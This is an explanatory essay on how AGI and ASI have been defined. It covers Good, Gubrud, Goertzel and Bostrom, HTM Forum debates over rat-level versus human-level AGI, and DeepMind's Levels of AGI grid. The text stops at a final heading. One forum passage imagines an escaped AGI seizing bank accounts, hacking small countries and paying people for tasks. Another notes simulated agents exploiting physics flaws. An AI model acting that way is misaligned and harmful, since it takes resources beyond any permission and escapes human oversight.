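# Artificial superintelligence defined as AI that does all human thinking better, and whether AGI needs it

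## The two terms and the question about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do a wide range of mental tasks, as a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds humans in all, or virtually all, human mental abilities. Most writers require less of AGI than of ASI, but they disagree about how much less, and a few use the terms interchangeably. The leading AI companies have named AGI as their goal, so the disagreement is partly about what those companies are trying to build.

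In 2021 and 2022, hobbyists in online forums shared a short definition of ASI as AI that can do every mode of human thought better than humans can. A mode of thought is a distinct kind of mental work, such as mathematical reasoning, language, social judgement, memory or planning a movement. The definition raises the question of whether building AGI requires building ASI. People who argue over this are often answering different questions, which the history of the two terms partly explains.

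### Where the terms came from

Superhuman AI was defined decades before the term "AGI" was coined. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The definition is about as demanding as it could be, because the machine must far outperform even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

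B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but guessed that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He compared the value of such a machine with that of the economist J. M. Keynes, whose worth to the world another author had put at 100 billion pounds or more. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much as Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

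The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" was in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology, where the term was a side matter. Gubrud used it to mean machines that "rival or surpass the human brain" in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Because of the "or" in "rival or surpass", the term covers both human-level and superhuman machines.

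Gubrud joined them because a computer that could reason through a problem like a person would also work without tiring, have direct access to fast calculation and stored facts, and not need a 20-year education before it could be copied. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote. He expected real systems to take unfamiliar forms and bypass human equivalence altogether. In another respect, he required less than Good did, since the machine does not have to be conscious or have skills its job does not need. A system that could run a mine and plan a battle would qualify even if it could not appreciate poetry.

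The term then went unused until about 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, another researcher, however, told an Intel interviewer that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

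Goertzel wanted the name to contrast with narrow AI, meaning AI that works on one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he described a first workshop in Bethesda in 2006, where he found that many AI researchers had been hiding an interest in general intelligence for fear of harming their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Under the loose definition that accompanied the term, quoted in Jasmine Sun's short history *agi (disambiguation)*, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was built. The definition doesn't use human ability as a standard. AGI came into wide use as a claim about breadth, and other people later added different required levels of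 ability.

"Superintelligence" replaced Good's word through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could run on a digital computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, even though they do things no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they are worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

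Most people now quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted on AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers). Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, which refers to "many very general cognitive domains" and "the best current human minds". Wilks comments that the definition has to include many domains because machines have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

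### The ladder of narrow AI, AGI and ASI

Together, these terms form a scale of increasing capability. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives a typical version. Narrow AI does a precise task such as medical diagnosis or chess, often better than people do. AGI can carry out any cognitive task that a human can. Superintelligence is far beyond the best human brains in virtually all domains. The paper adds a fourth level, "ultraintelligence", for AI that can also improve its own architecture. This makes self-improvement part of the definition, whereas Good inferred the power to design better machines from his definition of ultraintelligence.

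Tim Urban's essay *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published on the blog Wait But Why in 2015, introduced hobbyists to the three-step ladder. They were still arguing about it nearly two years later. In *Artificial Super-Intelligence*, a thread on the programmers' site Code Project, TheOnlyRealTodd summarized the essay as saying that once a self-learning computer reaches the human level, or AGI, it jumps very quickly to ASI and is then as far above us as we are above an ant. The poster did not believe this. A machine built by lions, with only lion knowledge to learn from, would not leap into another dimension of intelligence, and the poster saw no reason why ours would. Another member replied that evolution had got from ant-level to human-level intelligence without help from any greater intelligence. A third, who had worked with expert systems for almost 30 years, wished that nobody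 had coined the term "AI".

The two sides disagree about how AI gets from one level to the next, but both assume that AGI is level with humans and ASI is enormously above them. Many writers don't separate the terms this way. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, writes "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" and gives both terms one definition, which is nearly Bostrom's. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* applies "superintelligent" even to the lowest level, narrow AI, with chess programs as the example. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that the literature often uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Some of this is carelessness, but it is partly because the levels rank AI only by how capable it is, while the definitions behind them set two different requirements.

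### Coverage and superiority

"Every mode of human thought, and better" combines coverage and superiority. Coverage is how many human modes of thought a system has, and superiority is how far it exceeds humans in those modes. Goertzel made much the same distinction in a paper that formally separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree. He added that no real system can be literally "general", because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

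A machine can have superiority in one kind of thinking with almost no coverage of the rest. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in 1997, but it could not have discussed the match afterwards. Kasparov (2017) called the machine conclusive proof that computers could surpass humans in complex cognitive tasks, and noted that it examined 200 million positions a second to his two or three. He also noted that chess suited it because the game has strict rules and a clear goal.

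Even within one mode, a program that is better than humans overall can be worse at particular problems. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A human sees at once that the position is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, rates it as clearly winning for White until someone plays the moves out. Good had worried about something similar in the 1960s. He wrote that a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory", and he suggested shuffling the pieces' starting positions so that memory alone would not be enough.

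The meaning of "better" also depends on a third thing, the comparison group, which could be the median person, experts, the best individual, or a large organisation. Sun asks, "Better than some humans, or all of them?" The definitions differ on this, and some don't specify a group.

| Definition | Coverage | Superiority | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses | Any individual, however clever |
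| Gubrud, AGI | Industrial and military work that needs a human mind | Rivals or surpasses, in complexity and speed | The human brain |
| Bostrom, 1998, superintelligence | Practically every field | Much smarter | The best human brains |
| Goertzel, AGI | A variety of problems, including new ones | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds | Humans, without saying which |
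| Hobbyist definition of ASI | Every mode of human thought | Better, by any margin | Humans, without saying which |

The last two rows give different definitions, although they look alike and people treat them as paraphrases of each other. Assuming for now that abilities can be compared on a scale, the hobbyist definition requires a system to exceed the comparison group in every mode, by any margin. Bostrom's requires a large margin, but only in nearly every mode "of interest".

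A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose there are thirty modes of thinking. A system slightly better than people in all thirty is an ASI by the hobbyist definition but not by Bostrom's, which requires a large lead. A system far better than people in twenty-nine but slightly worse in the thirtieth, such as judging how a remark will go down at a dinner table, could meet Bostrom's definition. It fails the hobbyist definition, which requires a system to be better in every mode, so that its weakest ability decides whether it qualifies.

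The difference between the two definitions matters if AI improves unevenly, as AISafety.info expects. According to the site, AI will probably far outdo people at some important tasks while still trailing them at others, and only later reach the human level in everything. If that is right, we should expect systems of the second kind, which the two definitions classify differently.

### Four questions in one

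"Does AGI need ASI?" can mean at least four things.

1. Meaning: does "general" already mean superhuman?
2. Aim: must builders aim at ASI in order to get AGI?
3. Outcome: does AGI, once it exists, bring ASI about?
4. Sufficiency: is AGI short of ASI enough for what people want?

The question of meaning is about words, but its answer affects the other questions. Gubrud's definition allows a superhuman machine, and his argument almost requires one. OpenAI's definition, which Sun quotes, requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so it demands superiority in part of human ability and sets no standard for the rest. AISafety.info reports that people more often use the term for systems with at least human-level general competence, which would include a machine that doesn't outperform anyone. If AGI means ASI, the next two questions are settled too, because building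 AGI would be building ASI. The question of sufficiency also disappears, because no AGI would fall short of ASI.

If AGI is a lower bar than ASI, whether a project to build AGI must aim at ASI is an engineering question. The methods that give a machine its last few human abilities may also push its other abilities far past the human level, so that a project with a human-level target has to overshoot it. The uneven profile of AI abilities makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that the project must aim at ASI. A team that aims at human-level ability everywhere, and ends up with a system whose abilities are mostly far above that, has reached something close to ASI without aiming at it.

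The question about outcome is whether AGI would lead to superintelligence, and the answer could be yes even if superintelligence is not the aim. A builder not aiming for superintelligence could get it anyway if their AGI went on to improve AI. Good's intelligence explosion is the classic argument for this, though it starts from a machine already far above human level. AISafety.info also allows that superintelligence may come soon after the lower milestones. The poster with the lions accepted that AGI means human-level AI but denied that much would follow from it.

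Whether AGI is enough depends on what someone wants it to do. The operator of Gubrud's automated mine may be satisfied with a machine that manages as well as a competent person and runs around the clock. Bruce Klein, who helped Goertzel organise the 2006 workshop, mainly wanted human immortality, and Goertzel persuaded him that a very good way to approach it was to build AGI that would solve the biology of life extension. No human biologist has solved it, and we can't tell from the definition of AGI whether Klein needed a machine better than the best biologists or only a great many tireless machines about as good as them.

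## What AGI hobbyists meant in 2021 and 2022

Good, Gubrud and Bostrom all measured machines against people. On the HTM Forum, where amateurs, engineers and some researchers discussed how to build AGI, members often measured machines against animals instead. Some thought a machine about as clever as a rat would already be AGI. If they were right, a project could build AGI without coming close to ASI. Other members expected AGI to do everything a person does, or more.

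The forum belongs to Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, a sheet of tissue that makes up about three quarters of the human brain. Numenta's founder argues in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, that the whole neocortex runs one repetitive algorithm. The company's theories, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) and the Thousand Brains Theory (TBT), describe how the neocortex's repeated circuits, called cortical columns, learn sequences and build models of the world. A forum member wrote in *AGI - what part does HTM/TBT play?* that HTM is based on the idea that software copies of the columns will produce AGI.

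Two threads from the winter of 2021–22 contain most of the argument. The member who opened *Why do members here think DL-based methods can't achieve AGI?* favoured deep learning (DL), the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, and asked why a forum of brain enthusiasts thought it was so far from AGI. The member admitted to knowing very little neuroscience. The other thread, *10-15 Year Plan to Artifical Human Intelligence?*, opened with a request for proposals covering the whole path to human-level intelligence, including ways to tell whether each part was working.

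### A rat, or a mind above ours

Members of the deep-learning thread had two very different ideas of AGI. One member worried about an AGI getting loose on the web. It would have an intellect much more powerful than ours and would learn, so it could take over bank accounts and hack into the resources of small countries. It could also hire people by putting a million dollars in their accounts, emailing to tell them, and offering another million for "a little task".

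Another member replied, "You expect too much too soon," and said the first AGI "sets a very low bar", roughly that of a not very clever animal. The member called it "rat brain" but thought even a rat was probably too ambitious. The machine might do little more than find its way around, look for rewards, avoid hazards and adapt when its surroundings changed. Nobody would call it intellectual, though it might drive a taxi or deliver pizza.

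The two members were partly talking about different times, since the first AGI could be only as intelligent as a rat and a later one could be far above us. But the member who feared the hacker described AGI itself as an intellect above ours, which makes it superhuman by definition and excludes a rat-level machine, however early it comes. In the other member's view, a team could build AGI without giving it any ability that only humans have.

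One argument for the animal bar came from the history of AI. A member of the 10–15 year thread described a long-running cycle. People say that a computer can't do some task because it needs intelligence. Then someone gets a computer to do it, and people decide that the task wasn't a sign of intelligence and choose another. The member didn't expect this process to end in real AI, though many people do. In the member's view, "true" AI had to be general and adaptive, at the level of a wild animal running a maze or persuading an experimenter to give it food.

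The same member thought that a self-driving car with a credit card and a few scripted dialogues could survive in a city indefinitely, and even earn a living as a taxi, with less AI than the average chimp or raven. In a 2022 thread, *Google DeepMind claims they're close to achieving human-level AI*, a member proposed almost the same car as a test of general intelligence, in which it would get the best available AI and a credit card and have to survive. The two posts conflict over whether surviving this way would take general intelligence. The 10–15 year post has the better argument, because a builder who knows in advance what a taxi will face can script most of it.

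The member who proposed the survival test was carrying in the shopping when a raven got into the car, opened a bag, found some meat in plastic wrapping and started eating it. Ravens did not evolve among cars and plastic, so the bird must have used some more general ability. A supporter of deep learning was unimpressed and replied that simulated agents also find new strategies, and that some had learned to exploit flaws in the physics of their simulated worlds. The supporter added that the raven could find food but had no idea how a car works, and that if this was the most that AGI required, there was little point in continuing the conversation.

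### Rats against MuZero

One member made the fullest case for the rat in an argument about MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The member wrote in the deep-learning thread that a rat can solve thousands of problems, and that programmers could write a program for any one of them but had "absolutely no idea" how to write one program for them all. Another member asked for a specific problem that a rat could handle and MuZero could not, and could think only of mazes, which software had more or less solved.

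The reply named no such example because the G in AGI stands for "general", and on this view no single task matters to the question. The member wrote that MuZero needs a game with precisely specified rules and a million trials to get good at it, then another million if the rules change a little. Rats can learn plenty of things in a few trials, including tasks that involve number, colour and category, and they can apply what they learn in one test, such as pressing a lever, to others. The member concluded that "the rat is way out in front, at least for now".

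The member cited no studies of rats, and the million was a round figure. The account of MuZero is also a little unfair, because DeepMind did not give it the rules of its games, and it learned from play to predict what its moves would lead to. But DeepMind trained it on each game separately, which matters most here. A system can play Go better than any human and still have to start again for chess. MuZero had superiority with almost no coverage, while the rat has wide coverage of the problems rats face, though people can write a program to match it at any one of them.

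The number of trials an animal needs also depends on whether evolution's trials are counted. Members argued about this in the DeepMind thread in 2022. One pointed out that simulated agents took millions of attempts to stumble on a clever solution, whereas an animal may have one chance to find it before it dies. Another answered that the agents start from nothing, while the animal is the product of millions of years of evolution across countless organisms. A further post noted that human DNA holds only about 700 megabytes, most of it inactive. That is too little to pass on a trained brain but enough to pass on an algorithm.

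If so, evolution gave the rat a good way of learning rather than a set of answers, which makes the comparison with MuZero fairer than it seems. But a laboratory rat has spent weeks or months moving about, sniffing and looking for food before its first test, and nobody counts that experience as trials.

The rat's supporters could also have compared it with stronger AI systems than MuZero. The member who defended deep learning in the DeepMind thread cited an experiment in which DeepMind trained agents on a vast range of simulated tasks and the agents could then solve new ones on the first try. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that members argued about most, could do many new language tasks after seeing a few examples. These systems had far more training than any rat, and each worked only in its own setting, either text or a simulated world, but animals were no longer the only ones that could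 learn something new in a few trials.

Some members also cared about energy use. One said the human brain runs on 20 watts and saw no way for deep learning to match its abilities on that much power, let alone a raven's on a fraction of it. Asked whether a kilowatt would be acceptable, the member calculated that running the AI in an electric car for five to eight hours would use about a tenth of the battery. That seemed tolerable, but a kilowatt was probably too much for a drone. A supporter of deep learning would have accepted 100 kilowatts in return for superhuman memory and reasoning.

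Energy use affects where people can use a machine and what it costs them, but not whether the machine is general. A machine that used a kilowatt to do everything a rat does would be as general as the rat. The number of trials a machine needs does matter, because one that needs a million attempts can't deal with a situation it meets only once.

### Where other members set the bar

Near the end of the original discussion, a member wrote that the deep-learning thread had mainly shown how little people agreed on what AGI is. A selection of posts shows that the forum's members had very different standards for what counts as AGI.

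| AGI should match | What a member wanted it to do | Thread |
|---|---|---|
| A not very clever animal | Find its way, seek rewards, avoid hazards, adapt | Deep-learning thread |
| A wild animal | Run a maze, or get food out of an experimenter | 10–15 year thread |
| A person | Speak, read and reason | *AGI* thread |
| A person or better | Reach human performance "and above" | DeepMind thread |
| Something more general than a person | Reason by analogy, and about right and wrong | *AGI* thread |
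| A mind far more powerful than ours | Learn, and pursue its ends through other people | Deep-learning thread |

Supporters of animal bars favored them because psychologists had spent many years testing rats, chimps and ravens, and those experiments could provide a graded series of challenges for successive machines. One member of the *AGI* thread thought this made long arguments about definitions unnecessary, because once people agreed on the tasks, any software that could do them without task-specific programming would be AGI.

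Another member of the same thread saw no value in the early grades, writing "I don't care to make a mouse brain." This member's goal was Max Headroom, the computer-generated character from 1980s television, who can speak, read and reason. Since a mouse can do none of this, the member considered the matter "a binary proposition" in which a machine either had full human function or was unsatisfactory. A third member would have been delighted with the intelligence of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, and would have scaled up from there.

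One side wanted a milestone for research, and the other wanted something to talk to, like Max Headroom. Reaching the first would help with building the second only if machines acquired abilities in roughly the order in which animals evolved them. Language models learned to converse and write without first being able to do what a rat does.

In the *AGI* thread, too, a member set the bar above the human level. The member wrote that "AGI is not AHI", or artificial human intelligence, and took "general" to mean more general than humans. The member argued that such a machine would need to reason by analogy and about morality, which would require consciousness, needs and emotions. Without them, everything would have the same value to the machine, and it could not understand why eating babies is bad. It also could not learn language properly, because people learn words such as "water" together with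 the feeling of wetness.

The reply was that AGI is the ability to understand, learn and carry out intellectual tasks of a kind that only humans, and perhaps some animals, can now perform. Under this definition, morality, emotion, consciousness and language have no special status. An AGI could work out what someone means by "eating babies is wrong", and in which contexts it is true, without feeling anything, because this is just another intellectual task.

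This dispute affects ASI as much as AGI. Defining ASI by every mode of human thought requires a list of those modes, and these two members would have written different lists. If feeling counts as a mode of thought, a machine that outperformed everyone at every task could still fall short of ASI.

### Pattern discovery, or whatever the brain does

Some members defined general intelligence without using a creature as the standard. One defined it as pattern discovery and equated it with unsupervised learning, which means finding structure in data without labels or rewards. In the deep-learning thread, this member argued that neither conditioning (learning from rewards) nor instinct is general, because conditioning serves particular goals and instincts serve particular needs. On this view, both can be useful additions to a general intelligence but are not part of it, so much of what the brain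 does has nothing to do with general intelligence.

The same member complained in the 10–15 year thread that most people on the forum took general intelligence to be "whatever the brain does". That defines intelligence by its material rather than its function, and would make the "artificial" in AGI meaningless. The complaint was exaggerated, but some members did hold a similar view. One listed supervised learning, unsupervised learning, learning from rewards and hard-coded knowledge, assigned each to a part of the brain, and concluded that AGI would need all four. In another post, a member asked, "What part of the drum makes the noise?" This member thought that general intelligence emerges from the whole brain, so building a working AI would require understanding most of it.

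Other members of the deep-learning thread thought the essential part lay outside the neocortex. One argued that the older structures underneath supply volition, desire and attention, and the neocortex works out how to satisfy those desires, an arrangement the member called "Dumb boss, smart advisor". On this view, a copy of the neocortex alone would have no desires to satisfy, and Numenta's columns would not be enough for AGI.

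Pattern discovery is the cleaner definition, but it is hard to apply. When a member asked its author how to measure general intelligence in an alligator or a squirrel, the author replied that one has to look inside the system and add up how well it predicts at every level. Squirrels have general intelligence, though far less developed than ours, and external performance alone won't show how much they have. The author also thought that people can measure, "however crudely", only an intelligence inferior to their own. That would mean no person could measure an ASI. But we can tell that a chess program is better than we are by losing to it, so the claim holds at most for measurements that depend on understanding how the system thinks.

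Under this definition, human-level ability has no special status, because pattern discovery has no natural stopping point. A rat, a person and an ASI would have different amounts of the same ability, and "AGI" would refer to the whole range. Defining AGI as whatever the human brain does instead gives builders a clear target and puts ASI somewhere beyond it.

The definition of AGI also affects how to build it. A member of the deep-learning thread suggested that someone who wants AGI to replace a factory worker should consider old-fashioned AI with hand-written rules, while someone who wants it to act like a human should study neuroscience.

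### ASI and the fast rat

Members said much less about what ASI meant. The member who opened the deep-learning thread supported brain-inspired networks as a way to "possible ASI" without defining the term, then asked in the next paragraph why deep learning was far from AGI. Hobbyists used "ASI" to mean AI that was better than people at every kind of thinking.

Professional sources also blur the distinction between AGI and ASI. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Artificial General Intelligence* treats the terms as synonyms, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) defines AGI broadly enough to include ASI.

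How far AGI is from ASI depends on where a hobbyist set the bar for AGI. If AGI can do every kind of human thinking at about the human level, it only has to become better than humans to be ASI. A rat-level AGI would also have to gain most human kinds of thinking, including language, mathematics and long-range planning. The low bar should therefore put AGI furthest from ASI, but some of its supporters thought the distance could be short.

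A member of the 10–15 year thread described engineers studying animals and building an AI with the abilities of a laboratory rat. The AI would have access to the whole internet and a vast working memory, and it would run a million times faster than a rat's brain. If it were set to work on how humans think, it "just might find the answer we cannot". In the same thread, a member called a rat that knows everything you know and thinks a million times faster "a fearsome thing".

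Another member did not think a rat-level AI could help anyone build a dog-level or monkey-level one, because if it could, real rats would already be helping. The member argued that humans tend to rediscover language, number systems and analogies but rats do not, so a system that generalises only at a rat's level would lack the tools it needed to help.

The answer was that a rat that lived for a million years would become something strange. At a million times normal speed, the machine would do that much thinking in a year. People are bad at breaking problems into pieces because they have a small working memory and forget their own thoughts, and a machine need not have these faults. Each piece would be small enough for a rat's mind, but the machine would have time for an enormous number of them. If it could reach conclusions in such small steps, it would "probably be superintelligent".

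The sceptic replied that a small working memory may be an advantage because it forces an animal to attend to one thing at a time. The sceptic added that computer chips already get hot at their current speeds, and that a machine that learns in the real world needs a body that can keep up with it. The most important reply was that thinking faster doesn't always mean thinking better. If you have only a few possible moves, a week's thought may lead to the same choice as a second's. The sceptic argued that a mediocre chess player couldn't beat a master even by thinking a hundred times faster, because the master's strength comes from finely tuned judgement and memory.

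The chess example is a good argument against speed without learning, but a weaker one against the machine the members were discussing, which could use its extra time to study. Leaving aside whether speed alone can make a mind superhuman, the fast rat's supporters did not explain how a rat, which can't read, would use its internet access.

This sceptic also estimated that AI might be about 1% better than the best people. The member wrote that humans in 2021 were the best problem-solvers in the history of the earth because they form societies, keep documents and make products. In the member's view, an AI might break every human record and combine every kind of greatness in one body, but it could not be an order of magnitude better than humans.

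The member gave no calculation for the 1% and did not say what it was 1% of. The member made the prediction to argue against expecting too much, but the predicted machine would still beat the best people at everything. That would make it an ASI in the hobbyists' sense, though not in Bostrom's 2014 sense.

Some hobbyists who set a low bar for AGI still expected a lot to follow from it. A member of the DeepMind thread thought people would have to design AI only until an AGI could create its own successor, and guessed that this would happen at about the level of a non-primate mammal. In the 10–15 year thread, a member likewise expected the first "basic" AGI to help create the next. This member thought it would need only a subset of human abilities, and compared trying to copy a whole human to asking Henry Ford to make a car with legs. These members did not need to aim at ASI, because they expected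 machines to do the later design work. The sceptic's point about dogs and monkeys applies here too, since no animal below the human level has ever designed a mind.

### What became of the predictions

The members who doubted deep learning made several wrong predictions. One tried Codex, OpenAI's system for writing code, and reported in the deep-learning thread that it soon produced errors only a developer could fix and seemed little better than looking up answers on a website for programmers. The member concluded, "It will not change the way professional developers code," but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The member also predicted in the same post that it would take a long time to increase data and computing power tenfold over GPT-3, but developers did so within about two years.

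The post also said that big data alone does not make reasoning "magically appear". This claim has held up better. Later models reason well enough to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but besides using more data, their developers trained them by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer could check.

Members disagreed even about whether GPT-3 could multiply. One reported that it handled numbers of up to seven to nine digits very well. Another asked why, if it could really do mathematics, it was unreliable from four digits upward, and suspected that its training data had included the answers to shorter problems. The second member was right to distinguish learning answers from learning a method, but the criticism applied to one model, and deep learning later improved.

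In a post about chatbots, a member predicted that AI would need to understand the world and have human-level general intelligence to hold complex conversations, and that by then it would be useful for much more than conversation. AI systems now hold complex conversations and are useful for much more. Either they have human-level general intelligence or conversation never required it, and we can't tell which from the prediction. The cycle described in the 10–15 year thread can tempt people to conclude every time that the task never required general intelligence. People can also make the opposite mistake of crediting AI with general intelligence when the test was easier than it looked.

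In the 2022 DeepMind thread, a member hoped to see a self-driving taxi within 20 to 30 years but would not have bet on it. That prediction was already too cautious, since Waymo had been carrying paying passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in driverless cars since 2020. The low-bar member had suggested that a rat-level AGI might replace a taxi driver, but hardly anyone considered Waymo's cars AGI. The cars do only one job and can't do most of what a rat does.

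The DeepMind thread began with a claim by Nando de Freitas, one of the company's lead researchers, that "the game is over" in the search for AGI. The first members to respond did not believe him, but a supporter of deep learning doubted that other methods would catch up with it any time soon. Other methods have not caught up so far, and deep-learning systems have proved the sceptics wrong about code and conversation.

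The sceptics' main claim, that deep learning can't achieve AGI, is harder to judge because they did not agree on what AGI was. People still argue about the methods as well. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that "there is another new architecture to find", one that would bring as big a gain as the design behind today's language models did. Marcus treats this as a concession. But Altman could expect a better architecture without believing that AGI is impossible until somebody finds it, and he doesn't claim that in the quoted words.

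A member revived the deep-learning thread in about the spring of 2024, after a long silence, but the later posts did not settle the argument. The member said that the need for giant clusters of processors showed that the whole approach was wrong, because people do not need a power station to think, and that methods with sparser, more random connections would win in the end. Someone who replied conceded that using so many resources meant that nobody had found the right architecture yet, but said that evolution had used far more, so the resources now being used might be close to the least that intelligence requires. The same person added that research into the alternatives was booming but had not produced results, and that toy problems were no longer enough.

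Another member had "climbed up onto the fence" after asking two different language models to solve a problem together, passing information back and forth, and trying to get them to write larger programs in stages. The models soon began congratulating each other on their ideas and trying to arrange a video conference. The member concluded that the models had most of the logic for general tasks but lacked a short-term memory that they could keep revising, perhaps over thousands of steps. AI agents can now work through long tasks like these, including software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

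## The view that AGI is human-level and superintelligence is a separate step

Most definitions of AGI in use today require a machine to do roughly the full range of human thinking about as well as a person does. This standard is well above the hobbyists' rat and well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. On this view, superintelligence is a further step, and people who have built an AGI can choose not to take it.

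Bergmann and Downie write in their guide for IBM, "Superintelligence is not a prerequisite of AGI." Their example is a machine about as intelligent as an average person. They also make the machine conscious, but only so that it counts as "strong AI" too, an older term for a machine with a real mind. Under their definitions, every ASI would still be an AGI.

### The argument from ordinary people

The main argument for this view is that people are generally intelligent, even though no person is superhuman in every mode of thought. So general intelligence can't require being superhuman in every mode.

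Both premises are hard to reject. The human mind is the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes it describes something else. A very gifted person might beat the median person in every mode of thinking, but nobody beats the experts in all of them, and most people are below the median in at least one.

Some people can't form mental images and others can't recognise faces, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. In *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues use a similar point to explain why a machine should not have to pass every task in a test of AGI. They write that individual people "lack consistent performance across all possible tasks, but remain generally intelligent". They expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage of the tasks, though probably not all of them.

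A mathematical paper, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), disputes the first premise. It argues that people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines, and that they find everyday language easy only because of regularities in the world around them. It concludes that human ability isn't general in any formal sense and that "human-level" is just "a sociological comparison". The point about people is fair, but it doesn't support defining AGI as ASI, because the usual definitions of ASI also compare machines with humans and are equally sociological.

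Ordinary people have general intelligence without being superhuman at everything, so general intelligence neither means all-round superhuman ability nor physically requires it. This doesn't show that engineers can build a machine with the same balance of abilities, because, as Gubrud pointed out, a computer starts out with fast calculation and a vast store of facts.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues turned the human-level view into a classification. Their grid separates superiority, which they call performance, from coverage, which they call generality. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly limited task or set of tasks, and the general column is for those that do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated the examples themselves in 2023.

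| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson, detectors of abusive comments | None in 2023 |
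| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | ASI, none in 2023 |

The general cell at level 0 contains Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so all of its generality is human. At level 1, the narrow cell includes SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved toy blocks in a simulated world, and the general cell contains the first wave of chatbots. The narrow cell at level 2 also includes language models, but only for tasks such as short essays and simple code. DALL-E 2, which makes pictures, reached the expert level because it drew better than most people. It fell short of virtuoso partly because it drew hands with the wrong number of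 fingers.

The researchers place Deep Blue one level below the top, even though it beat the world chess champion, and Stockfish at the top, despite its trouble with blocked positions, but they call their examples approximate. AlphaFold is a clearer case of narrow superhuman AI because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists can.

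In the general column, a system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. The researchers rated ChatGPT an Emerging AGI in September 2023 because it was competent at short essays but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. A system can therefore be superhuman at a few things without reaching a higher general level. An ASI has to outperform everyone at a wide range of tasks, and it might also do things people can't, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

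The grid has four levels of AGI below ASI. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's definition, which requires machines to outperform humans at most valuable work, is closer to Virtuoso AGI. So people who disagree about whether a machine is an AGI may just have different levels in mind.

Percentiles rank a system among people but don't measure how far ahead of them it is. A machine slightly better than the best human is one level above that person, and a machine a thousand times better would be on the same level as the first machine. The grid's definition of ASI is therefore closer to the hobbyist definition than to Bostrom's, though it covers most tasks rather than all.

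The grid also has fewer levels for the range of tasks a system can do than for how well it does them. Morris and colleagues allow only "narrow" and "general", so a machine with half the human modes of thought has no obvious column. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), describe five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this as a correction to Morris and colleagues. The missing levels are a problem for anyone who wants to stop short of ASI, because one way to do that is to leave out some abilities.

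### A person and a research field

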